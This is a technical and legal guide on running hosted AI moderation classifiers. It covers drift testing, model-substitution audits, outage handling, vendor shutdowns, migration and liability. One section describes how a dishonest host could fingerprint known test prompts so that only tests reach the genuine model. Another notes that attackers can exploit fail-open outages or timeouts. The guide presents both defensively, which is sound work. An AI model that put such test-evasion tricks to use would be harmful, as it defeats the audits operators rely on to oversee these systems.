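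The coin-toss reasoning holds only if both sides of the comparison are single runs. If the operator compares today's run with the majority verdict from ten earlier runs, the majority will be steadier, and noise alone can produce an uneven split. The same problem arises if the operator picks messages because the classifier flagged them in one run and then uses that run as the baseline.

With fewer than about 25 changes, the operator should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If the direction of each change were random, five changes would all go the same way 6% of the time, and eight would 0.8% of the time. An update that reverses 1% of verdicts will change about three in a set of 300 messages, enough for a person to notice but too few to trigger an alarm.

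McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. If 20 messages lose their flag and 20 gain one, the test statistic is zero even though 40 verdicts have changed. Comparing the total number of changed verdicts with the noise measurements can catch this. If two runs of an unchanged classifier usually differ on ten messages, a difference of 40 is almost certainly real, whatever the split between lost and gained flags.

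### Avoiding false alarms

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in twenty, or about 18 times a year (365 × 0.05). If the operator tests ten categories separately, it will get about 180 false alarms a year, and the staff will soon stop reading them.

A stricter rule with a repeat works better. When a result passes the 1% level, the system sends the set again at once, compares it with a different baseline run, and alerts somebody only if the second result also passes:

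| Rule, applied daily | False alarms a year, one test | False alarms a year, ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the 5% level | 18 | 183 |
| Alarm at the 1% level | 4 | 37 |
| Alarm if two separate runs both pass the 1% level | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The repeat costs only a few minutes, because a real update will still be there on the second run.

Vendors sometimes introduce changes gradually, so each day's run should be compared with the fixed baseline, not the previous day's run. Otherwise, a change spread over three weeks could look like 21 days of ordinary noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests a CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations. Suppose ten changed verdicts a day is normal and the number rises to 14. No single day looks alarming, but if the chart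 adds up each day's excess over 12, it gains two points a day and reaches an alarm limit of 20 after ten days.

Daily tests suit self-harm and threats, and weekly tests are probably enough for milder categories. The operator should also run the full set whenever the vendor announces an update and whenever it upgrades its own gateway. The example service's drop in recall from 90% to 80% caused 15,000 extra misses in a month. A daily test would have caught the drop within a day, because about 30 of 300 harmful reference messages would have lost their flag.

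### After an alarm

The operator should check its own side first, because a colleague changing a threshold is a more common cause than an unannounced new model, and easier to fix. If the settings and gateway haven't changed, a reviewer should read the messages whose verdicts changed. If most of them resemble the Indonesian football club case, the update is an improvement and the operator may only need a new baseline. If they are threats that used to score 0.8, the operator should contact the vendor the same day with the dates and examples.

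A new threshold can often repair part of the damage. These invented figures show what an operator might find when it runs its labelled messages through an updated classifier:

| Model and threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.50 | 90% | 1.0% |
| New model, 0.50 | 80% | 0.6% |
| New model, 0.40 | 87% | 0.9% |
| New model, 0.35 | 90% | 1.3% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 restores recall, but the example service would wrongly flag about 3,000 more harmless messages a day than it did with the old model. At 0.40, it would miss 150 more harmful messages a day but wrongly flag slightly fewer harmless ones. The best threshold may differ by category.

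Recalibration needs more labelled messages than detection does. If the classifier catches 270 of 300 harmful messages, its true recall could plausibly be from about 86% to 93%. The operator should also choose the threshold using one part of the labelled messages and check it on the rest, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari's threshold did worse on prompts they hadn't used to choose it.

Then the operator rechecks the live messages that the classifier allowed since the last normal test run, starting with the most dangerous categories. If it tests daily, that is one day's traffic. An operator that requested "latest" can go back to the dated version while it investigates, if the vendor still offers it.

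The operator can keep a fixed core of messages in the reference set so that it can compare results from year to year, and add a new group every few months, with its own baseline, to cover current slang. The set can't detect a fall in recall caused by users changing how they write while the classifier stays the same. To find that, people have to label a fresh sample of live messages from time to time.

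### Auditing which model answers

In related work, researchers examine whether a company that sells access to a language model is running the model it advertises rather than a smaller one or a compressed copy. This matters most to operators that pay a company to host an open-weight classifier.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed the best-known test, called model equality testing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain and examine it. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, and collects answers of up to 50 tokens. It then counts how many positions in a pair of answers contain the same token, and averages this count over many pairs:

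difference = agreement within the service's answers + agreement within the copy's answers − 2 × agreement between the two

If the service and the copy run the same model, two answers should share about the same number of tokens on average whether both come from the service, both come from the copy, or one comes from each. The auditor adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, and the difference should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the service share 12 tokens on average, two from the copy also share 12, but one from each shares only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups 1,000 times and counts how often the difference is at least 6.

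The test often misses subtle substitutions. When Cai and colleagues compared smaller models with their compressed copies, it detected the swap less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Mixing answers from the right model and a substitute also made detection harder. Simpler methods did no better. Classifiers trained to tell original from compressed models by their writing were right about half the time, and asking a model its name revealed its family at best.

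Frequent checks were also expensive until recently. The two papers by Chauvin's group estimate the yearly cost of hourly tests at the prices of GPT-4.1. They also give each method a detection score, in which 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the test compares | Yearly cost | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Texts of up to 50 tokens (Gao and colleagues' test) | $146 | 0.67 |
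| First words of answers to borderline prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Probabilities the model gives to its first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The cheapest method is to send the single letter "x" and check the probability the model assigns to each possible first token. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached in 2025 reveal these probabilities. Like them, a moderation score is a number instead of a word, which is another reason for operators to store scores.

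With this method, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None involved OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer. The other two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new server, so some of the 37 may have made no practical difference.

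In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 services with borderline prompts for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Newer audits focus on hosts that try to avoid detection. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service with a genuine local copy of the model, using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers hosts that substitute a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. It also warns that an honest host can look dishonest, because hosts choose settings such as the randomness of answers and the default instructions, and rarely document them. An operator should therefore ask its host for these settings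 before accusing it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models.

Most of these methods need the model's weights or a trusted copy, so they don't work for a classifier the vendor keeps private. The reference set is still the main tool for most hosted services, because it only requires comparing the classifier's current answers with its past ones.

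### Could a vendor recognise the test?

A vendor can easily recognise the same thousand messages arriving at 3 a.m. every day. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could store a fingerprint of each known test prompt, or look for text that resembles one, and send only those requests to the genuine model. The tests would then pass while real users got a cheaper model.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a moderation vendor hiding a change from a test, and a company that gives its classifier away has little reason to. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider caught hiding a change would suffer more than one that had simply made it. A test is more likely to miss a change for an innocent reason, such as the vendor storing answers to repeated messages to save computing time.

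Operators can, with little effort, make test messages harder for the vendor to recognize by spreading them across the day, mixing them with live traffic, and using the same access key for both. They can also hold back a second group of similar messages, send a new portion of it each month alongside the core set, and record how many messages of each kind the classifier catches in each group. If recall stays at 90% on the core set but falls to 75% on several hundred fresh messages of the same kind and difficulty, the vendor may be storing answers or treating the familiar messages differently, and the fresh result is more trustworthy.

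## Preparing for outages and the end of a service

Sometimes a hosted classifier returns no result because its servers are overloaded or the vendor has shut it down permanently. The application must then either fail open, letting messages through unchecked, or fail closed, holding them back.

Outages are common enough to plan for. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) describes an incident that lasted about 36 hours on the first weekend of November 2025. Two earlier incidents that year lasted about 50 and 90 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) and its status notice of 6 June 2025. The timeline in Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) shows that OpenAI took more than an hour to end another incident in April 2026 by adding capacity.

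OpenAI described all four as raised error rates, so some requests probably still succeeded, and an application should try again before it treats the classifier as down. If a fifth of requests fail at random, all three of three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The application should wait longer before each new attempt, because thousands of customers retrying at once can keep an overloaded service down.

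### What happens by default

Microsoft's filter in Azure OpenAI fails open. When it is down or too slow, the unfiltered answer arrives with status code 200, which means success, and an error inside the filter results, as in this sample from Microsoft:

```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

An operator that wants to fail closed has to write code that checks for this error and withholds the answer. It can test the code by saving the sample and feeding it to the application, since it can't switch off Microsoft's filter.

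OpenAI lets the developer decide how an application responds when moderation fails. When an application requests moderation scores along with a generated answer, either the input result or the output result can contain an error in place of scores. OpenAI's Python, JavaScript and Java samples stop the program when this happens. If a developer leaves out the check for this error, the application could fail open by accident, for example by treating a missing flag as "not flagged".

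The AISIX gateway has a setting for whether to block a user's message when a check on it can't be completed. Checks that call an outside classifier have a separate setting for the model's answers. Both settings now block by default. Before version 0.11.0, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway let unchecked user messages through by default. The next vendor outage will therefore also stop the applications of some operators who upgrade without reading the release notes.

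These settings don't cover all traffic. In monitor mode, which records what a check would have done without blocking anything, messages go through when the classifier is unreachable, even if the operator chose to fail closed. Files that users upload or download through the gateway's file routes are never checked, and the usage records don't show that the files went unchecked. An operator has to screen uploads before they reach the gateway.

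Adding a backup language model can also let requests skip a check by accident. Operators often group several models so that the gateway can switch to another when one fails. In AISIX, a check attached to one model doesn't run on requests addressed to the group, even when the gateway sends them to that model. The operator has to attach the check to the group as well.

### A four-hour outage

Suppose the example service's hosted classifier is down for four hours, during which users send about 166,700 messages, 833 of them harmful. The last row of this table applies if the operator can switch to the self-hosted classifier from the earlier example, which misses 20% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

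| What the application does | Harmful messages delivered | Harmless messages held back |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the hosted classifier as normal | 83 | 1,658 |
| Fails open | 833 | 0 |
| Fails closed | 0 | 165,833 |
| Switches to a self-hosted classifier | 167 | 3,317 |

Failing open adds 750 missed harmful messages. Failing closed holds back about 165,800 harmless ones, or 199 for every harmful one, because one message in 200 is harmful. Failing closed makes sense if delivering one harmful message is worse than holding back 199 harmless ones. That claim is hard to defend for insults on a forum, but much easier to defend for sexual messages to children.

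The ratio of harmless to harmful messages can change during the outage. Vendors report outages on public status pages, so people who know that an application fails open can tell when to exploit it. If the harmful share rose tenfold, to 5%, failing open would add 7,500 misses, and failing closed would hold back only 19 harmless messages for each harmful one.

Attackers may not need to wait for an outage. If very long messages make the classifier time out, anyone can get one through an application that fails open. The application should hold back a message that repeatedly times out while the classifier is still processing others.

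### Different choices for different messages

One setting for the whole application is usually too crude. The better choice depends on what happens if the message goes through, who will see it, and whether the sender can wait:

| What the application is checking | Reasonable choice during an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent's request to send money or delete files | Fail closed | Nobody may be able to undo the action |
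| A chatbot's answers to children | Fail closed, or offer only prepared answers | A bad answer could do serious harm |
| A public comment on a news site | Hold the comment and tell its author | Many people could read it, and a few hours' delay costs little |
| A private message between adults who know each other | Fail open and recheck later | A delay would end the conversation |
| Questions to a company's internal coding assistant | Fail open and keep a log | The users are known, and the language model may still refuse |

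Neither failing open nor failing closed works well for messages about self-harm. Many applications show a helpline number when the classifier flags such a message. During a four-hour outage, the example service would receive about 33 of these messages. If it failed open, it would not show the number for about 30 that would normally trigger it. If it failed closed, someone in crisis would get an error message. A better plan is to show the helpline number to everyone until the classifier is working again.

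### Between open and closed

Delay works well for comments and reviews. The application puts each one in a queue and checks it when the service recovers. The time needed to clear the queue depends on how much faster than normal the vendor lets the operator send messages:

hours to clear = hours of outage × normal rate / (maximum rate − normal rate)

If the vendor allows 1.5 times the normal rate, a four-hour queue takes eight hours to clear, and at 1.2 times it takes 20 hours. An operator should look up its rate limit before relying on a queue. A queue is of little use in a live chat, where most people will leave long before the answer arrives.

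The application can also restrict the riskiest features and leave the rest running. It might stop accepting images, switch off an AI agent's tools, or hold messages only from new accounts. Suppose accounts less than a week old send 5% of all messages but 40% of the harmful ones. Holding just their messages for four hours would stop 333 harmful messages and delay about 8,000 harmless ones. That is 24 harmless messages for each harmful one, compared with 199 if the application held every message.

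A local fallback does best in the table above, with only 84 more misses than in a normal four-hour period, but it has to be ready before the outage. An operator that installs an open-weight classifier and never uses it may discover during an outage that its threshold is wrong or that the server can't handle the traffic. Sending the classifier a small share of live messages every day would reveal problems like a wrong threshold earlier, and an occasional test at full load would check the server's capacity.

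A second hosted service is easier to maintain, but the two vendors may share a supplier. For example, a Cloudflare outage could cut off both OpenAI's endpoint and a fallback that also uses Cloudflare.

Operators that fail open should check the messages they let through once the classifier recovers. For the four-hour outage, it would find about 750 of the 833 harmful messages and wrongly flag 1,658 harmless ones. At ten seconds each, reviewers could read all 2,408 in under seven hours. Operators can then remove public posts and contact people at risk, though they can't undo what users have already seen.

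The operator needs a list of the messages that passed unchecked during an outage. The AISIX gateway records a reason such as "lakera_timeout" when a failed check lets a message pass. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that an empty reason field doesn't prove the gateway checked everything, so the application's own log should record whether each message received a score.

### Two outages caused by faulty updates

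Security vendors send out new detection rules quickly to keep up with attackers, and one faulty update can affect thousands of customers within minutes.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new rules to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on companies' computers, and they made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch that had gone unnoticed since February. One type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The missing value didn't matter at first because earlier rules and tests accepted anything in the last field. One of the July rules needed the 21st value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list in memory. This crashed the whole machine because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows.

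Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

CrowdStrike hadn't tried these rules on a small group of customers before sending them to everyone. It now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The rules arrive separately from new versions of Falcon, so staying on an old version doesn't freeze the rules. Operators that pin a safety classifier to one version should ask whether the vendor also freezes any blocklists and rules around the model.

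The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is a closer parallel, because it started with a classifier. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, its servers receive a new file listing the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200, and the software failed.

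Websites on Cloudflare's newer system showed error pages. On the older system, traffic continued, but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots blocked many real people.

A wrong score is harder to notice than an error. If a safety classifier gave every message a score of zero, the application would let everything through and its monitoring would show a healthy service. An operator can guard against this by sending the classifier a test message containing an obvious threat once a minute and treating a low score as an outage. This takes only 1,440 requests a day.

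Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only some of the new files were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and all services were normal by 17:06. (Cloudflare later gave the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes.)

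Many customers couldn't change their Cloudflare settings during the outage because the dashboard's login page depended on another Cloudflare service that was down. When the dashboard came back, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed it again. Operators should therefore build the switch for bypassing a classifier into their own software, so staff can reach it when the vendor's dashboard is down.

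Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the company's network should have let traffic pass with a "passable classification" when the bot model failed. Cloudflare now tries to "fail stale", which means continuing with the last configuration that worked. Where it can't, it chooses between failing open and failing closed case by case. A gateway could likewise keep yesterday's version of an operator's policy file if today's doesn't load. Old settings don't help when the classifier itself is unreachable, so the operator still needs a plan for that.

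### When the service ends

Perspective, which publishers such as the New York Times built into their comment systems, will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool as AI has improved, and offers no direct help with migration.

Jigsaw stopped handling requests for higher quotas in February 2026. This is a problem for customers who want to score a large archive before the service disappears. At one request a second, for example, scoring two million texts takes 23 days.

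Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so that people can still compare new classifiers with Perspective. The release contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, which have to be downloaded from the original datasets. An operator can use it to see how a replacement differs from Perspective on public text, but not on its own users' messages. They also suggest that Jigsaw could hand Perspective to a group able to maintain it. Meta did this in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

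A vendor can also retire one model and keep the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company told developers on 28 April 2025 that it would remove its text-moderation models, and that it removed the numbered version, "stable" and "latest" on 27 October. Pinning a version protects an operator from changes to the model only while the vendor still offers that version.

Six months is generous compared with the notice Smyte's customers got. Smyte sold tools for detecting abuse and fraud, and Twitter bought it in June 2018. npm, which runs the main public site for JavaScript packages, was a customer. npm's Laurie Voss wrote that Smyte announced the sale at 6 a.m. and shut down its service 30 minutes later (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2018). Developers could no longer publish packages or register accounts, which suggests that npm's software failed closed.

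Some of Smyte's customers had multi-year contracts. The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning* reports that Twitter later admitted it could have given customers better notice.

Many companies that sell classifiers for AI applications have recently changed hands. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists purchases of AI security companies, including eight worth more than $2.5 billion in total. The outcomes for customers have varied:

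| Company | Buyer | What happened to its product |
|---|---|---|
| Smyte | Twitter | Closed almost at once |
| Lakera | Check Point | Continues under a new name |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike planned to build on it in its own platform |
| WhyLabs | Apple, reportedly | The platform became open source |

Check Point (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera. Lakera Guard is now part of Check Point AI Guardrails, and Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* documents the address that applications call. A data sheet from Check Point (2026) describes a version that customers run in their own environment, which would make them less dependent on the hosted service.

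Pangea's products included AI Guard, which looks for sensitive data, and Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike wanted Pangea for a broader product covering AI systems from development to use. A new owner may prefer to sell the whole platform to customers who want only a classifier.

GeekWire found signs that Apple had bought WhyLabs in 2025, though neither company had announced a deal. WhyLabs has since made its monitoring and security platform open source. Its customers can keep using the software, but they have to run and maintain it themselves or find someone who will.

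The sale of a vendor doesn't usually lead to an immediate shutdown, but it did with Smyte. When a vendor announces that it is being sold, the operator should update its supplier inventory, save a copy of the current terms, and check that its fallback works.

### Moving to another classifier

The operator should first save whatever will disappear with the old service. For each message it still holds, it should record the old scores, the date, the model's name, the threshold and the action taken. If the rate limit is too low to score every message, it should begin with the reference set and the messages that people have labelled, because these are the most useful for comparing classifiers.

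Next, the operator runs both classifiers on the same live messages but acts only on the old one's results. AISIX's monitor mode can do this by recording which messages the new classifier would have blocked. For the example service, a 5% sample over two weeks would contain 700,000 messages, about 3,500 of them harmful. The new vendor will receive real users' messages during this trial, so the operator has to settle privacy terms with it first.

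The old and new categories rarely match. This is a rough mapping from Perspective to OpenAI's endpoint, based on their published categories:

| Perspective | Closest OpenAI category | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Threatening harassment, threatening hate, violence | Whether to allow descriptions of violence, such as news reports |
| Insult | Harassment | How rude a message has to be before the application acts |
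| Identity attack | Hate | Whether to protect groups that OpenAI's definition leaves out |
| Profanity | None | Whether to add a list of banned words |
| Toxicity, severe toxicity | None | How to combine several scores into one decision |
| None | Self-harm, sexual content, illicit acts | What to do with flags it has never received before |

The operator should compare languages in the same way. An operator that moved from Perspective's 18 languages to Detoxify's seven would lose moderation in at least 11.

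Old thresholds don't carry over to a new classifier either, because its scores have a different scale. Discourse, which makes forum software, has a Perspective plugin that can warn authors before they post and alert moderators afterwards. Its instructions suggest a threshold of about 0.85 for the warning and describe scores above 0.9 as highly toxic. The same numbers could be far too strict or too lax on another classifier.

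The operator can start by keeping the number of flags the same. The example service's old classifier flags 14,450 messages a day. The operator can run a full day's messages through the new classifier, sort them from highest score to lowest, and set the threshold at the score of the 14,450th. Reviewers will then have about as much work as before, though they won't see all the same messages. If 10,000 messages are flagged by both classifiers, each classifier also flags 4,450 that the other doesn't.

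Reviewers should read a sample from both of those groups. The operator will start missing the kinds of harmful messages that only the old classifier flagged. After the review, the operator can adjust the threshold for each category, using labelled messages to check recall.

The last step before the deadline is to rehearse the switch. The operator moves 1% of traffic to the new classifier, then 10%, then all of it, and monitors flags, delays and complaints at each stage. It then blocks the old vendor's address for an hour at a quiet time. Anything that breaks during that hour, such as an old nightly job, still depends on the old service. Parts of the application that fail open won't visibly break, so staff should also search the logs for failed calls. If all goes well, the operator can cancel the old access keys and ask the vendor to delete any stored messages.

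An operator still using Perspective in early December 2026 has less than four weeks for all of this. It should save its scores first, because it can finish adjusting thresholds in January but can't get new scores once Perspective has shut down. It also needs to check what its application does when Perspective stops responding. If the application fails open and nobody replaces the classifier, moderation will stop on 1 January, and a service like the one in the example would miss an extra 4,500 harmful messages every day.

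## Assigning responsibility in contracts and law

Suppose a support forum with members in the UK and the EU sends every post through a gateway to a hosted classifier, and hides any post that scores 0.5 or more for self-harm. A member posts a message urging a 16-year-old girl to hurt herself. In October the classifier would have scored it 0.72, but the vendor has since moved the classifier to a new base model without telling customers. The message now scores 0.44, so the forum shows it, and the girl reads it and ends up in hospital.

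The person who wrote the message is the most to blame, but may be anonymous or have no money. Four companies also played a part:

| Company | What it knew | What it controlled | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the classifier misses some messages | The threshold, the testing and what happens to a post | Whatever its terms and safety policy tell members |
| Gateway maker | Nothing unusual, since the score passed through unchanged | How the score reached the forum | Software that carries requests |
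| Vendor | That it had changed the model, and perhaps that recall on self-harm had fallen | The model, and whether to announce the change | A working service, usually with no stated recall |
| Base-model developer | Its model's general weaknesses | The base model | Access to the model, usually with no promise of accuracy |

The vendor knew that the scores had changed, and the operator knew that this forum would publish anything scoring below 0.5, but neither knew both facts.

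### Why responsibility scatters

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of "many hands". *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that hosted AI services make the problem worse. A company that built a purchased component into its product used to control the result, but now each supplier keeps control of its own part after the sale and can change it at any time. A large vendor also depends little on any one customer, so it can offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for the results of its use.

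Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain, usually one or two steps away. The forum's operator may not know which base model the classifier uses, and the vendor may not know that teenagers read the forum. A proper risk assessment needs both facts, so neither company can carry one out alone.

Interviews with people who build AI systems support this legal and technical argument. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 of them and found that they often didn't regard the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer. Engineers build software from modules so that nobody has to understand how every part works, but this also makes it easy to treat harm that starts in another module, or appears further down the chain, as someone else's job. Twenty-seven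 interviews can't establish how common this attitude is. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, suggests that companies could start by stating more clearly who is responsible for which task, and a contract can do some of that.

Later work has mostly extended this account. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each company plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions under which it considers accountability impossible, including gaps between organisations. That seems too pessimistic for the forum. If the operator has kept its scores and the vendor has kept its release dates, the sequence of events is fairly clear, and the hard part is deciding who should pay.

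### The case for holding the operator responsible

The opposing view is that the operator chose the classifier, set the threshold and runs the forum, so it should be responsible for the result. Of the four companies, the girl has dealt only with the operator, and she can't be expected to find out who supplied a base model. Running a reference set daily would probably have revealed the change within a day.

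Regulators and lawyers often hold organisations responsible for how they use automated systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for acting on its output. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Deka Chambers, 2026) gives an example from a statement on English law, in which a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool can't escape liability to a patient by blaming the tool's developer.

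Holding only the operator responsible gives the vendor little reason to behave differently. The vendor could warn every customer with one email. Without that warning, each customer has to label and run thousands of test messages to discover the same fact.

It can also reward ignorance, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it. An operator that never tests can say it didn't know about a problem, but one that tests daily and then does nothing for a week has no such excuse. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company primarily responsible but also hold suppliers to account according to what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft helped to fund the research, which makes the case for regulating suppliers a little more striking. Their approach is better because the girl needs one company she can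 realistically claim against, and that company needs a way to recover the vendor's share.

### What standard terms let a customer recover

The operator usually can't recover much. Suppliers typically provide online software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). The law firm EM Law (2026) adds that AI contracts often make the customer solely responsible for verifying results. A vendor that builds on another company's model may have accepted such terms itself, and the law firm Pinsent Masons warns that the vendor may pass them on to its customers.

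Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* gives another reason why customers on standard terms rarely succeed: the provider of a general AI system is unlikely to know what they use it for. That reason is weaker for a safety classifier, because a company that sells a self-harm score knows customers will use it to find messages about self-harm.

Most cloud contracts also cap the supplier's liability. The standard agreements of Amazon and Microsoft have long set the cap for paid services at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Here is what such a cap would mean if the girl's claim cost the operator $500,000 and the vendor were entirely to blame:

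| Operator's arrangement | Fees over 12 months | Most it could recover | Left for the operator to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free classifier | $0 | Nothing, or a small fixed sum | About $500,000 |
| 50,000 messages a day at Microsoft's 2024 price | $7,200 | $7,200 | $492,800 |
| 1,000,000 messages a day at the same price | $144,000 | $144,000 | $356,000 |

To recover even these amounts, the operator has to show that the vendor broke a promise. Service-level agreements don't help much, because they usually cover uptime rather than accuracy. A classifier that returns a score of 0.44 for every request within a tenth of a second would have perfect uptime. If the vendor does miss the uptime target, the usual remedy is a credit against the next bill.

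The vendor's documentation may also weaken the customer's case. OpenAI warned about continuous upgrades, so a customer who requested "latest" could hardly claim to have expected a fixed model, though one who requested the dated version could at least point to OpenAI's description of it as consistent. Operators should also check the list of permitted uses. For example, an operator that relies on the service in emergencies when the terms forbid it gives the vendor a defence.

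In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many of these exclusions to be reasonable, and EM Law advises that AI disclaimers must be very specific to meet this test. A business also can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. These protections may not apply if another country's law governs the contract, as it often does with American vendors.

The cap binds only the operator, which agreed to it. The girl has no contract with the vendor, so she could sue it for the full amount if the law gives her a claim.

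### What an English court would probably ask

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. Its main conclusion is that existing law can handle such cases without a special liability regime for AI, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The statement doesn't bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes it as likely to be persuasive.

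Without a contract, the girl would normally have to prove negligence: that a company owed her a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a foreseeable injury. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises how the UKJT thinks this would work at each level of the supply chain. Applied to the forum, its reasoning would probably give these results:

- The operator is the easiest company to sue. The UKJT expects a professional who fails to investigate or test an AI tool to be in breach of duty, and a court might take a similar view of an operator that tested its classifier once and never again.
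- The vendor resembles the developer of a narrow medical tool, who may owe a duty to patients if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. A silent update makes errors harder to detect.
- The base-model developer probably owes the girl nothing, because people can use a general model in far too many ways for it to foresee this one.
- The gateway maker did nothing wrong, since its software passed on the correct score.

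The UKJT also suggests that a developer is more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to reduce risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, because it could discourage developers from fixing problems. But a developer that leaves a known fault alone also risks a claim, and the firm expects that concern to outweigh the discouragement.

Some organisations owe a duty that they can't delegate. A hospital, for example, is liable to a patient if a fault in a bought-in tool causes harm, even if the hospital took every reasonable step. It would then have to claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. An ordinary online forum probably has no such duty, but a hospital that runs a chat service for its patients might.

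The girl's lawyers would also need to show that the update made a difference. The simplest way is to send the message to both versions of the classifier and compare 0.72 with 0.44. If the old version no longer exists, they could argue from recall. The share of current misses that the old model would have caught is at least:

(old recall − new recall) / (1 − new recall)

If the update cut recall on self-harm messages from 90% to 60%, it accounts for 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of the messages missed since, so it is probably the reason any particular one got through. If recall fell only to 85%, the share is 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%, which is below the civil standard of more likely than not. On these figures alone, the update is the probable cause of a particular miss only if it more than doubled the miss rate. Courts are wary of relying on statistics alone, and a record of how the old model scored similar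 messages would be stronger evidence.

A&O Shearman reports that courts may draw inferences in the claimant's favour when a defendant caused the uncertainty by failing to keep information. An operator that avoids testing in order to stay ignorant therefore risks having a court draw such inferences against it.

Failures by two companies can both count as causes. If the vendor had announced the update, or the operator had tested that week, the forum might have hidden the post. A court could hold both liable and divide the cost between them. Mishcon de Reya explains that in some cases it may be enough that each failure "materially contributed" to the harm, even if nobody can show that any one was decisive.

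### Whether outsourcing moves a legal duty

Four sets of rules bear on hosted classifiers in Europe. None of them lets an operator hand its own duty to a vendor.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Does outsourcing shift the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In full effect since February 2024 | Platforms explain their moderation decisions and how far they automate them | No |
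| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal-content duties since March 2025, child-safety duties since July 2025 | Services assess and reduce risks from what users share | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In effect since January 2025 | Financial firms control the risks from technology suppliers | No, but regulators also oversee the most critical suppliers |
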